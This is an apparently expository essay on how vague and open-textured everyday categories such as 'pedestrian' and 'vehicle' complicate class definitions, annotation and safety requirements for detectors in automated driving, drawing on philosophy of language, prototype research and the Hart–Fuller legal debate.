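# Vague and open-textured object categories as a specification problem for machine perception

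## Why everyday categories are hard to define, and where a detector needs the definition

A person stands astride a bicycle at a red light, with both feet on the road and both hands on the handlebars. An automated vehicle stops behind. Its software has to assign the person one category from a fixed list, and the two closest are "pedestrian" and "cyclist". Competent speakers of English can still hesitate over which word applies, even though the light is good, the camera image is sharp, and everyone at the junction knows what the person is doing.

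The software chooses using a detector, a trained model that locates objects in sensor data and assigns each a class and a score. A *class* is an entry in the detector's list of labels. A *category* is the set of things to which people apply an everyday word such as "pedestrian". Engineers generally want the class to stand for the category, or for some purpose close to it, and they write a definition to connect the two. How much can a finite definition settle before the vehicle goes on the road, and what can make the system acceptably safe in the cases the definition leaves open? Philosophers and psychologists were studying the limits of definitions long before anyone trained a detector, and their work suggests that the hesitation at the red light does not come only from an oversight by whoever wrote the list.

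### Definition by conditions

A traditional definition lists conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for membership in a category. Every member meets each condition, and anything that meets all of them is a member. For example, a prime number is a whole number greater than 1 that has no divisors except 1 and itself. This definition determines whether any given whole number is prime, and no future discovery will require changing it.

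"Pedestrian" is harder to define. *Mixed Signals* (2025), a driving dataset, defines pedestrians as "Individuals traveling on foot" and notes that this includes people walking or running. As a necessary condition, travel on foot excludes a woman waiting at the kerb, a man asleep on a bench, a toddler on her father's shoulders and anyone who has fallen over in the road. As a sufficient condition, it includes a motorcyclist who uses his feet to push his machine backwards into a parking space. Defining a pedestrian as someone able to travel on foot would include most drivers. A better definition is a person on or near a road who is not in or on a vehicle, but then someone must decide whether wheelchairs, skateboards and roller skates are vehicles. The annotators probably had little trouble with any of this because they already understood the word, whereas a model has to learn it from labels.

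Under some labelling instructions for street scenes, the annotator imagines that the human moves one metre and stops again. If the human would walk that metre, the label is "person"; if the human would use a device, it is "rider". The instructions also label someone who stands beside a bicycle, with both legs on the same side of it, as a "person", which seems to imply that someone waiting astride a bicycle at a red light is a rider. The one-metre test is less helpful here, because people astride bicycles often shuffle forward a metre on their feet.

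### Vagueness and the sorites argument

A word is vague if it has borderline cases, things to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply even when all the facts about them are known. In a 1902 dictionary entry quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, Charles Sanders Peirce attributed this uncertainty to the speaker, whose "habits of language were indeterminate", and not to any information the interpreter lacked.

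Someone walking beside a bicycle is plainly a pedestrian, and someone riding it is plainly a cyclist. Between the two, she might put one foot on the near pedal and push herself along with the other, as if on a scooter. The sorites argument (from the Greek for "heap") turns a series like this into a paradox by making the steps small. For example, 101 people, numbered 0 to 100, could each take a bicycle along the same hundred metres, where person *n* has her weight on the bicycle for *n* metres and walks the rest.

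1. Person 0, who walks the whole way, is a pedestrian.
2. For every *n* below 100, if person *n* is a pedestrian, then so is person *n* + 1.
3. Therefore person 100, who rides the whole way, is a pedestrian.

The reasoning is valid, by mathematical induction, but the conclusion is false. Since the opening premise is true, line 2 must be false. In classical logic, this means that for some *n*, person *n* is a pedestrian and person *n* + 1, who rode one metre more, is not. Few people believe that English fixes any such number, and theories of vagueness differ over how to solve the problem. Whoever writes a class list cannot wait for a solution, because software that gives every object exactly one label will draw a line somewhere in the series, and the everyday meaning of "pedestrian" does not determine where.

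Adding a third class for doubtful cases helps less than one might expect. Twilight lies between day and night, but the start of twilight is just as unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as the standard illustration of higher-order vagueness, the view that "borderline case" has borderline cases of its own. Some philosophers, including Crispin Wright, think higher-order vagueness is an illusion. Even if they are right, an annotator with three classes has to judge two boundaries instead of one.

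People who write definitions can stipulate that a person counts as a cyclist from the moment both feet leave the ground. But according to the encyclopedia, they can't change the ordinary word's meaning by decision, any more than a speaker can make "child" literally mean "person under eighteen". The stipulation creates a technical term with the same spelling as the ordinary word. This term may be a very good one, and it can reasonably be judged by its simplicity, fruitfulness and closeness to established usage. The danger is that annotators, and later the readers of a safety claim about "pedestrians", may still understand the word in its everyday sense.

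### Ambiguity, generality and poor visibility

Other problems with class names look like vagueness but need different treatment. One is ambiguity, where a word has more than one meaning. *Mixed Signals* has a "Motorcycle" class that covers scooters and mopeds, and a class for portable personal mobility vehicles that covers electric scooters. "Scooter" here can mean a small motorcycle with a seat or a board with a handlebar, and whoever writes the class definitions can fix the problem by saying which is meant. The distinction between ambiguity and vagueness is less clean in theory than in practice. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, counts vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the competing precise meanings are very close together, as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm" are for "tall", whereas the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated. Even so, choosing a dictionary sense will not settle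 the case of the person astride the bicycle.

A word is more general when it covers more things. "Road user" is more general than "pedestrian" because it also covers cyclists. But a general term need not be vague: "prime number" applies to infinitely many things and has no borderline cases. The person at the red light is clearly a road user, so a broad class can be clear where two narrower ones are not. "Road user" still has borderline cases, such as a trader who keeps a stall on the pavement.

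For perception, the most important confusion is between vagueness and poor visibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates cases that are borderline relative to a means of inquiry from cases that are borderline absolutely. In its example, people cannot tell by looking whether a boy is obese, so his mother calculates his body mass index and checks whether it exceeds 30. If the result is marginal, she turns to a weight-for-height chart. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method would settle the question. Similarly, a man walking along a verge at night in heavy rain, who fills a dozen pixels of the image, is a borderline case relative to that camera, even though he is clearly a pedestrian. The next frame, another sensor or a shorter distance will probably show that he is one, but no sensor will ever settle whether the person astride the bicycle counts as a pedestrian.

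A detector's score may not distinguish uncertainty about the object from uncertainty about where the category begins. Égré suggests that when people judge a sentence like "Safia is tall", they combine uncertainty about Safia's height with uncertainty about where "tall" begins. A score of 0.5 for "pedestrian" could likewise arise because rain obscures the object or because it is unclear whether the word applies. Slowing down to get a better look makes sense in the rain, but it does not help decide what counts as a pedestrian.

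Open texture is the philosopher Friedrich Waismann's term for the possibility that a new kind of case will arise that an empirical word's existing definition does not settle. Even a word with no known borderline cases can have open texture. For example, people who defined "pedestrian" before stand-up electric scooters reached the streets had no reason to say whether scooter riders count.

### Family resemblance and prototypes

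If people do not carry a list of conditions in their heads, they must use the word some other way. Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested one in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), using "game" as his example. Board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic Games are all called games. Many involve several players and end with a winner and a loser, but patience has only one player, and a child throwing a ball against a wall and catching it neither wins nor loses. Chess and tennis require different skills, and ring-a-ring-a-roses requires hardly any. Wittgenstein compared these overlapping similarities to those in a family, where some members share a build and others a nose or a way of walking, but no feature need be common to all.

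Family resemblance and vagueness are separate matters. "Tall" is vague even though it depends only on height. If a committee drew up a closed list of games, the list would have an exact boundary even if the games had no feature in common.

Psychologists took up the idea in the 1970s. Rosch (1973), in *On the internal structure of perceptual and semantic categories*, argued that members of a category differ in how closely they resemble its clearest examples, and that this structure affects how people learn the category. This work led to prototype theory, which holds that people categorize things by their similarity to those examples. The theory's basic measure is typicality, which is how good an example of its category people judge a thing to be. People rate typicality reliably and are quicker to confirm that an item belongs to a category when it is typical.

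Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, then asked where typicality comes from. They took six common categories, with 20 items in each, for which they already had typicality ratings. The vehicles ran from car, truck and bus at the top, through bicycle and wheelchair, down to skates, wheelbarrow and elevator. Four hundred students each saw six item names and had a minute and a half per name to write down the thing's attributes. Two judges removed attributes that were obviously false and filled in obvious omissions. Every attribute then received a weight, the number of items in the category that had it, and the family resemblance score of an item was the sum of the weights of its attributes:

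score(*i*) = Σ *n*(*a*), over all attributes *a* of item *i*

If 14 of the 20 vehicles had wheels, "has wheels" added 14 to the score of each of those vehicles. An item scores high when it has many attributes that are common in its category.

| Category | Rank correlation of score with typicality | Attributes shared by the five most typical items | Attributes shared by the five least typical items |
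|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicle | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapon | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

In four of the categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 items, and in the other two, none did. Yet when Rosch and Mervis described the results to participants and audiences, people generally insisted that there must be many common attributes, even when they could not name one that survived counterexamples. The last two columns suggest why. Someone who hears "vehicle" thinks of cars, trucks and buses, which do have a lot in common. A class definition drafted from the examples that come to mind will fit those examples, so an engineer who writes one this way can fall for the same illusion.

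Further experiments looked at resemblance to neighbouring categories. For pictures of cars, the less typical a car was, the more attributes it shared with trucks, buses and motorcycles (a correlation of −0.86 between typicality and overlap). For chairs, compared with sofas, stools and cushions, the correlation was −0.67. People had learned these categories long before, so the correlations don't show what causes what. To test for a cause, Rosch and Mervis built artificial categories out of letter strings such as JXPHM, XPHMQ and PHMQB, in which each string shares most of its letters with the next and no letter appears in all six strings of a category. Participants learned to tell one such category from another. They made an average of 2.8 errors on the central strings and 5.5 on those at the ends, and even after practice they took 560 milliseconds to identify a central string and 692 to identify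 an end one. They also ranked the central strings as better examples. These differences vanished in a control set where every string had the same score. They came back when participants had to learn the control set against another category that shared some of its letters. Errors then rose from 7.1 on the least overlapping strings to 12.6 on the most overlapping.

This is good evidence that patterns of shared attributes produce typicality. Many readers drew the stronger conclusion that membership itself comes in degrees, so that a sled is less of a vehicle than a car.

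### Typicality is not degree of membership

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, tested that inference by running the same kinds of experiment on categories with exact definitions. They compared sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable with odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure. Participants gave graded ratings to examples of all eight, and in a second experiment they verified membership faster for the better examples in both groups. In a third, the researchers first asked new participants whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. The participants judged categories such as odd number to be well defined, but still graded the examples. Educated adults will say that 400 is a better even number than 798, even though they don't think 798 is only partly even.

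Graded ratings cannot show that a category has graded membership, because people also give them for categories where membership is certainly all or nothing. Armstrong and colleagues considered a dual account, in which people have a quick procedure for identifying instances and a separate concept that determines what belongs to the category. They did not conclude that all everyday categories have hidden definitions, and their results give no reason to think so.

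The design of the earlier studies supports the same conclusion. When Rosch and Mervis picked their car pictures, even the worst example had to be something people would clearly call a car, so the whole range of typicality lay inside the category. Their instructions also told participants to use the bottom of the seven-point scale for both very poor examples and non-members, so a low rating could mean either.

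A better sign of a borderline case is that people disagree about it or change their answers. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 students to judge, for 540 pairs such as apple and fruit, whether the first belonged to the second, and to repeat the task in a second session. The students agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, about highly typical members and unrelated items. They disagreed and often changed their minds about items of middling typicality, such as whether bookends are furniture. Égré reports that they were also divided on whether an elevator is a vehicle. Disagreement can have other sources, such as inattention, but it is at least disagreement about membership.

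A man on crutches, a woman crouching to tie a shoelace and a child in a dinosaur costume are unusual pedestrians, but they are fully pedestrians. A definition that treated them as partial members of the category would be wrong, and a detector that misses them has made an ordinary mistake. A person astride a bicycle is a different problem for the detector, because the category is unclear there and it has no firm correct answer to give.

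### From the class list to the planner

Different people each settle part of what a class means, starting with the list of class names and ending with how the vehicle moves. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, offers labels for 100,000 camera images in 28 classes, with "Pedestrian", "Cyclist" and "Bicycle" as separate entries. Choosing these classes settles, before anyone opens an image, that a person with a bicycle can be labelled as a cyclist or as a pedestrian next to a bicycle, but not as something in between.

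Cordts, Omran and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, used written class definitions both to guide the labelling and to control its quality. This is sensible, but such a check catches labels that depart from the definition and cannot be expected to catch a bad definition.

Annotators then apply the text to images. ASAM, a standards body for vehicle development, says that annotating the raw data creates the "ground truth" that developers need as a reference. That name fits clear cases, but in the red-light case the ground truth is whatever the annotator chose. ASAM also allows for labels on relations between objects, such as a pedestrian and a bicycle, which would let an annotator record the situation without having to choose a single noun for it.

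In training, the written definition drops out of sight, and the model receives only images and labels. In the kind of classifier Égré describes, the intermediate layers extract features from the image, the final layer computes a number for each class, and a formula converts these numbers into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts the model to reduce a cost, commonly −log of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's label. Suppose that the training images include many people astride stationary bicycles, alike in every way the model can use, and that annotators labelled a fraction *q* of them "cyclist" and the rest "pedestrian". If the model gives "cyclist" the probability *p* each time, and "pedestrian" the remainder, its average cost is

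−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

which is lowest at *p* = *q*. A score of 0.6 would then reflect a 60 percent habit among annotators, and the definition would have shaped it only so far as the annotators followed the definition. Real scores are messier than this.

Someone must also decide how to turn scores into a verdict. Detectors usually choose the class with the highest probability, but Égré points out that vagueness returns in near-ties between classes and in the choice of a threshold, which depends partly on how serious the errors would be. He links open texture to the case where even the most probable class has a very low probability, so that the object seems to fit nothing on the list. But a new kind of object may not produce such low probabilities. The probabilities must sum to one over the listed classes, and a model can assign a high probability to one of them even when the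 object is of a kind that was absent from its training data.

The planner comes last. It is the part of the driving system that chooses the vehicle's motion from the perception system's output. A planner that predicts movement by class may predict that a cyclist will pull away along the lane when the light changes and that a pedestrian will cross at walking pace. For this planner, the two labels differ only in the movement it predicts from them, whatever the annotators meant by them.

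The international standard ISO 26262 asks developers to avoid unreasonable risk from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers unreasonable risk from hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the intended function or its specification is inadequate or because people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. If a detector labels a person astride a bicycle as its definition directs, and the label leads the planner to prepare for the wrong movement, the detector has not malfunctioned. The definition is inadequate, so the problem falls under ISO 21448.

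## What a definition can settle in advance

If a planner prepares for the wrong movement because a class definition was inadequate, the definition's author can add rules for people astride bicycles, people who push themselves along with one foot, and any other doubtful cases that are reported. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that this work can never be finished for most of the words people use to describe the world. Even if he was right, how much of it can be done before the vehicle drives still matters, and that depends a good deal on what "settle" means.

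### Waismann's argument

In *Verifiability*, Waismann challenged the view, held by members of the Vienna Circle, that the meaning of a statement is the method of its verification. On this view, someone who understands "There is a cat next door" knows which observations would establish it. Waismann asked which observations those could be. In a passage quoted at length in Shapiro and Roberts's *Open Texture and Analyticity* (2019), he looks into the next room and sees a cat. He wonders whether he must also touch it, pat it and make it purr, and whether he could be certain even then. The creature might later grow to a gigantic size, or revive after death in conditions where normal cats do not. Past use of the word "cat" does not decide whether such an animal would be a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties, since nobody has ever had to talk about one.

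From examples like this Waismann worked backwards, and Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, sets out the order of dependence:

1. Nobody can verify an empirical statement conclusively, because the definitions of its terms are incomplete.
2. The definitions are incomplete because every description of a real thing is incomplete.

A description of a triangle that gives the lengths of its three sides is complete, since all its other geometrical properties follow from them. But one can always add to a description of a man at a kerb, for example by giving his height, his coat, the bag he is carrying and its contents, and the next detail might be one that the definition of "pedestrian" does not cover.

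A companion example, from Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, concerns a chair that vanishes. Someone goes to fetch the chair, sees it disappear and concludes that it was an illusion, but a moment later can see and touch it again. Wittgenstein asks whether we have rules that determine if such a thing may be called a chair. In Waismann's paper, a friend disappears and comes back. Ben-Yami, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, finds that a key example of Waismann's derives closely from Wittgenstein, whose drafts Waismann had been able to read. He also complains that Waismann does not satisfactorily separate semantic points from epistemic ones.

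The complaint seems fair to the cat passage, which shifts from whether the speaker can be certain to what he should say. If the animal turns out to be a lifelike toy, he was wrong about the facts, and a closer look would have corrected him. But if it is a living creature the size of a house, a closer look won't settle whether he should call it a cat.

Shapiro and Roberts define open texture without mentioning certainty. A predicate *P* has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of *P* nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether *P* applies to *a*. Established use includes any definitions already stipulated. They take a less fantastic example, the word "mother", from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. Adoption aside, speakers could once assume that the woman who produces the egg, the woman who carries the child and the woman who brings it up were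 the same person. Medical technology has separated these roles, and past use of "mother" does not determine which of the three women is the real mother.

"Pedestrian" rests on similar assumptions. People who use the word assume that an upright figure walking along a pavement is a human being who can be hurt and has decided where to go. A two-legged delivery robot would walk upright along the pavement without being human.

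### Missing cases or missing verdicts

Waismann's conclusion has two readings, one more hopeful for engineers than the other. Margalit, in *Open Texture*, summarises the argument as being that no set of rules can determine how an empirical term applies in all possible situations, because people cannot envisage all of them. If that is the whole difficulty, engineers can extend the definition as driving reveals new cases. Ogleznev, however, argues that open texture is an immanent property of an empirical concept, so a definition would fall short for internal reasons as well as because of unforeseen cases.

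Suppose the engineer had a complete list of everything that will ever appear on the roads where her vehicle drives. The list would include the walking robot, but it would not settle whether the robot counts as a pedestrian, so she could not finish the definition from the list alone. Knowing about the robot early would be very useful, because she could consult other people and decide in advance. But she would still have to choose the answer, because the meaning of "pedestrian" does not already determine it. The second reading therefore looks right for cases like this one. Larger datasets will reduce the number of surprises, but someone will still have to decide how to classify such objects.

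The argument does not apply to every concept. Waismann regarded mathematical concepts as closed, and Ogleznev discusses Waismann's example of Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody can verify the conjecture by checking each even number, because there are infinitely many. Yet the definitions of "even number" and "prime" leave no doubt about what would count as a counterexample. Incomplete checking is therefore a separate problem from an incomplete definition, and a test programme for a detector can have both.

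Many philosophers would also exempt the names of natural kinds from open texture. Waismann disagreed, and imagined a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but emitted a new sort of radiation. The usual answer is that speakers use "gold" for whatever has a certain underlying nature, which scientists now identify by atomic number. Future scientists could therefore find out whether the new substance is gold. Shapiro and Roberts neither endorse nor reject this answer, but they find open texture intuitively correct for artefact words such as "car" and "chair". Much of a detector's class list consists of artefacts, and most of the rest consists of roles, such as "pedestrian" and "cyclist". Scientific tests cannot settle whether a person on a stand-up scooter is a pedestrian.

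### No vehicles in the park

Lawyers have dealt with incomplete definitions for much longer than engineers have. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. His exchange about it with Lon Fuller in the *Harvard Law Review* became a standard reference, as *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020) recounts. Hart held that the rule has a core of settled meaning, which plainly covers an ordinary car, and a penumbra of debatable cases, such as bicycles, roller skates and toy automobiles. An official can turn away a car without any moral reasoning, but has to choose whether to allow roller skates because the rule's wording doesn't settle the case.

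Hart adopted the phrase "open texture" from Waismann in *The Concept of Law* (1961). According to Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, the two men were writing about different phenomena, and Hart's is closer to vagueness in law generally. Hart's examples support this reading. Roller skates were familiar in 1958, so the rule's drafters could have considered whether it covered them, whereas a hoverboard, which they could not have foreseen, would have been closer to Waismann's cat.

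Fuller denied that a rule's words alone settle even the core cases. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park, and other citizens who think it an eyesore and cite the rule against vehicles. A truck is clearly a vehicle, yet Fuller expected his readers to feel that the rule does not exclude this one. If the rule exists to keep visitors safe, a memorial does not threaten that purpose as a moving car does. On this view, people judge even an ordinary car to be forbidden only because they have tacitly assumed a purpose for the rule. Fuller used "purpose" to mean the good that the rule ought to serve, whatever its drafters had in mind.

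He made the same point with a rule against sleeping in a railway station. One man is a passenger who nods off sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. Another has settled on a bench with a pillow and blanket but has not fallen asleep yet. Only the passenger breaks the literal rule, although it was hardly meant for people like him.

Fifty years later, Frederick Schauer returned to the debate to defend literal meaning. He argues that the memorial is a puzzle only because the truck is a vehicle in the plain sense of the word. Officials may decide not to enforce the rule against it, but that is different from finding that the rule does not cover it. As Schauer reads him, Fuller must show that nobody can *ever* tell whether a rule applies without knowing its purpose, and one example cannot show that. Schauer also argues that deciding by the text takes less time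 and fewer resources. It may also produce fewer mistakes overall, because people who try to work out the best result in each case often get it wrong.

These are good reasons for literal labelling instructions when hundreds of annotators work on one dataset. But literal instructions lead to what Schauer calls overinclusion and underinclusion. If a developer defines "vehicle" as a motorised machine with wheels, the class includes the immobile truck on its pedestal and leaves out a moving horse-drawn carriage.

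An engineer also cannot rely on a definition's purpose to complete it. Hart pointed out in *The Concept of Law* that people who ban vehicles from a park have in mind the cars that would spoil its quiet. They have not yet considered how much quiet they would give up for a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, so their aim is as unsettled as the meaning of "vehicle". Similarly, a developer may want the class "pedestrian" both to predict how something will move and to protect people who have no bodywork around them. The walking robot moves like a pedestrian but cannot be injured, so the developer has to decide which aim matters more, even if she can measure both through the planner.

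### What people count as a vehicle

Whether "vehicle" has a settled core depends partly on how people use the word. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia (2020) asked whether dictionaries and corpora (large searchable collections of text), which American judges use to find ordinary meaning, agree with the judgments of ordinary people. In his first experiment, 206 online participants judged whether each of ten items was a vehicle. One group saw only the word. A second group saw a dictionary definition of "vehicle" ("a means of carrying or transporting something" and "an agent of transmission") attached to the invented word "ailac", so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about vehicles. A third group saw the same invented word with corpus data for "vehicle", which consisted of some sample sentences and a list of words that often occur near it, such as "electric", "motor" and "driver".

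The dictionary group's answers on this short list were fairly close to the ordinary ones, but the corpus group's were not. Only half of the corpus group accepted a bus as a vehicle, and they largely rejected bicycles, airplanes and golf carts, all of which most people in the first group called vehicles.

Tobia suspected that the corpus data had drawn people towards typical examples. He asked new participants, 82 of whom passed a comprehension check, to rate how far they agreed that each item was "a prototypical vehicle" and, separately, "technically a vehicle". He then correlated these ratings, across the ten items, with the share of people in each earlier group who had answered yes.

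| What the earlier group had | Correlation with "prototypically" | Correlation with "technically" |
|---|---|---|
| The word "vehicle" only | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Dictionary definition of "ailac" | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Corpus data for "ailac" | 0.93 | 0.72 |

The correlations are rough because they rest on ten items. Still, ordinary judgments of membership correlated almost perfectly with "technically" judgments and much less closely with typicality, which fits the distinction Armstrong and colleagues drew using odd and even numbers.

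A third experiment used 25 items and added 96 United States judges and 232 law students to a sample of 201 online participants. Legal training made little difference. Every judge given the plain word "vehicle" counted buses, trucks and ambulances as vehicles, while all three populations split about evenly on a wooden canoe. These results fit Hart's picture of a core and a penumbra fairly well. They are harder to apply to Fuller's memorial, because the commemorative truck on Tobia's list did not run, whereas Fuller's did.

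The definition performed worse on the longer list. Of the judges given the definition, 32.3 percent called a pair of crutches a vehicle, compared with 8.3 percent of those given the plain word, and most also accepted a baby carrier worn on the shoulder. Nearly all of them counted canoes, bicycles and airplanes as vehicles, while almost none of the judges given the corpus data did.

The last experiment had 2,835 participants and covered ten words, including "weapon", "furniture" and "food". To calculate error rates for it and for the third experiment, Tobia tried cutoffs of 50, 75 and 90 percent for the share of ordinary speakers who must say yes before an item counts as a member. For example, all the judges given the plain word accepted the bus, so the 32 percent of corpus users who rejected it were in error. Across the items, someone who relied only on the dictionary or only on the corpus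 would generally have been wrong 20 to 35 percent of the time.

Real annotators usually know the word they are applying, so the invented word makes this a severe test, but also the fairest available test of what a definition settles by itself. Even with the definition in front of them, the people who used it disagreed about zip lines, pogo sticks and drones. The error rates deserve some caution because the answer counted as correct for the canoe had only a bare majority behind it.

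Tobia warns against the Nonappearance Fallacy, his name for inferring that a word excludes a use because the use is absent from a corpus, even a very large one. A developer who found no horse-drawn carriages in her training images would commit the same fallacy if she concluded that they were not vehicles. Corpora may still be useful. Sytsma, in *Ordinary Meaning and Consilience of Evidence*, notes that some experimental philosophers have been moving in the other direction, from questionnaires towards corpora, and uses the park rule to investigate the tension.

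### Text against purpose

Unlike Tobia, who asked about a word, Struchiner and colleagues studied rules, which were the subject of Hart and Fuller's disagreement. They varied separately whether an act broke a rule's text and whether it defeated the rule's purpose. In one study, 200 volunteers judged violations of four rules, such as a ban on shoes in the house. If the owner wants clean floors, a guest in brand-new shoes breaks only the text of the ban, and a barefoot guest with muddy feet defeats only its purpose. The estimated probability that a participant would find a violation was 93 percent when the act went against both text and purpose, 62 percent for text alone, 22 percent for purpose alone and 4 percent for neither. Participants with legal training showed the same pattern.

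The one exception was the park rule, whose text-only case was a toy car. Participants mostly denied that a toy car was a vehicle, so for them it did not breach the text.

This apparent support for Hart depends on how the question is asked. In another study, 364 people rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, that someone had broken a rule. When the questionnaire also asked whether the person was morally to blame, average agreement was 4.58 for breaches of the text alone and 3.45 for breaches of the purpose alone. Without the question about blame, the averages were nearly equal, at 3.46 and 3.54. Struchiner and colleagues suggest that people mix blame into their verdict unless they can express it separately. Purpose also mattered more in doubtful cases. Across 24 of these, judgments that someone had broken the rule correlated about as strongly with other participants' judgments of blame (0.61)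 as with their judgments of the text (0.55). Hart could accept this, since he never claimed that the words settle cases in the penumbra.

Annotators may behave similarly. If a form has only a field for the class, an annotator who thinks the vehicle should be careful around a person may pick the class she expects to make it careful. This is only a guess, because no one in these studies was labelling images.

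Tanswell, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy*, avoided yes-or-no questions. Their participants saw two potential vehicles at a time. Depending on the condition, they chose the better example of a vehicle, the worse violation of a "no vehicles in the park" sign, or the bigger nuisance in a park. Comparative judgement turns many such choices into a score for each item. A common way to do this is to fit scores *s* so that

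P(*i* chosen over *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*s*(*j*) − *s*(*i*)))

which is one half when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as *i* pulls ahead. Both the wording of the sign and the intention behind it influenced the judgments of violation, which agrees with Struchiner and colleagues, and the method ranks the items more finely than a count of yes answers does. But the formula contains only the difference between two scores, so adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing, and no particular score marks the place where vehicles end. Choosing the better example also measures typicality, not membership.

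### Stipulating a sharper rule

A developer who needs a boundary that ordinary usage does not supply can draw one. Waismann allowed that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness, and Shapiro and Roberts give the example of agreeing to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. Rudolf Carnap's method, which he called explication, replaces an inexact everyday concept with one designed for some use. The new concept should be exact, similar to the old one, fruitful (it should support useful generalisations) and as simple as the other aims allow. It may be less similar if that makes it more fruitful. For example, the everyday word "fish" once included whales, but zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept because the animals it covers have far more in common.

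A rule that counts a person on a bicycle as a cyclist only when both feet are off the ground excludes someone waiting at a red light with a foot on the ground. Any annotator can check this by looking at her feet, so the rule secures agreement between annotators and gives "cyclist" a fixed meaning in a safety claim. But it does badly on fruitfulness, because she will probably ride away when the light changes, and the planner has to account for that. "A person astride a bicycle" would serve the planner better and is about as exact, so the developer cannot choose between the two definitions on exactness alone.

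Sharp rules also leave some open texture. The stipulation about feet uses the empirical words "person", "foot", "ground" and "bicycle". Someone without legs who rides a hand-powered cycle, for example, has no feet to lift. Even the rule about tall men omits the time of measurement, and most people are a centimetre or so taller in the morning than at night. The developer can stipulate an answer to each of these cases, and fairly soon the remaining doubts will matter to nobody. Shapiro and Roberts say much the same about technical terms in science and law, which people make precise enough for their purpose without ever being certain that they have ruled out every indeterminacy.

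### Narrowing the domain

Another option is to leave the definition alone and restrict where the vehicle drives. The operational design domain of a driving system is the set of stated conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which it is meant to work. A driverless shuttle confined to a fenced container port, where guards turn away bicycles and scooters, rarely has to classify someone who scoots along with one foot on a pedal.

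This reply is stronger than it may seem, because Waismann's argument requires only that an unsettled case be possible, whereas safety depends on how often such cases arise and what happens when they do. If they arise at a rate of λ per kilometre, and each leads to harm with probability *h*, a fleet that drives *N* kilometres should expect λ*Nh* harmful cases. To use invented figures, if one unsettled case arises every ten million kilometres and one in a hundred is harmful, a fleet that drives 500 million kilometres should expect 50 unsettled cases and 0.5 harmful cases. Gigantic cats add nothing to λ, but bicycles and scooters add a good deal, and a fence keeps most of them out.

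The developer can estimate λ only from past data. If test vehicles cover *n* kilometres without an unsettled case, and the rate is constant, then with 95 percent confidence λ is below about 3/*n*. Open texture gives a specific reason to doubt that the rate is constant, because λ can rise within months if a shop begins to sell a new kind of motorised board.

The domain's boundary is also defined in empirical terms, such as "heavy rain" and "urban street", that have borderline cases. Objects that the domain excludes may appear anyway, as when a cyclist rides past a sign that forbids cycling. To respond properly, the system must detect that it has left its domain, which may require it to recognise the kind of object that the domain was supposed to exclude.

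### A classifier that always returns an answer

A trained classifier appears to avoid the problem because it always gives an answer. A camera that records 1920 by 1080 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels per value, can produce 256 to the power 6,220,800 different images, which is a finite number. A classifier that picks the class with the highest score, and has some rule for ties, assigns a class to every one of them, yet fits in a file of ordinary size. It is also closed, as mathematical concepts are, because nothing a manufacturer builds in future can make the camera record an image outside that set. The classifier would refute the claim that no finite rule can return an answer in every case, but Waismann did not make that claim.

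Waismann's claim was about words and the things they apply to, whereas a classifier processes arrays of numbers. Let *w* be a situation on the road, *s*(*w*) the camera's image of it, and *f* the classifier, which gives an output *f*(*s*(*w*)) for every *w*. Let *g*(*w*) be the verdict that the class definition determines, given the established use of its words. If Waismann is right, *g* is a partial function, with no value for some situations. When *g*(*w*) has a value, the classifier is correct if its output equals that value and mistaken otherwise. In the remaining situations, there is no verdict to compare the output with.

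Two classifiers can therefore agree with the definition in every case it settles and still give opposite answers about the walking robot, without either being wrong by the definition. The training labels may not rule out either classifier, since a finite set of examples fits many different rules. People disagreed in a similar way in Tobia's third experiment. Participants in the dictionary and corpus groups had to answer yes or no for all 25 items, so both methods covered the whole list, but the judges who used them gave opposite verdicts on the canoe.

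A system that always returns an answer gives the planner an input on time, and the same software will normally give the same output for the same image. Engineers can also test the system on a picture of a walking robot before the vehicle encounters one on the street. If they work out how the vehicle would behave and decide to adopt the answer, the case is settled, because the people responsible for the system have made a choice and can give reasons for it. If nobody checks, the answer is an accident of training, and the next retrained version may reverse it even though the written definition hasn't changed.

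## Writing a class requirement that can be checked

If a developer does not want the vehicle's response to a walking robot to depend on an accident of training, she has to write down her decisions in a form that other people can check. ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 is an international standard for requirements engineering, the work of deciding what a system must do before anyone builds it. Under this standard, a good requirement is unambiguous (readers can interpret it in only one way), complete (they need no further information to understand it) and verifiable (someone can show whether the finished system meets it). The standard lists other qualities, such as feasibility, but these three cause the most trouble for class definitions.

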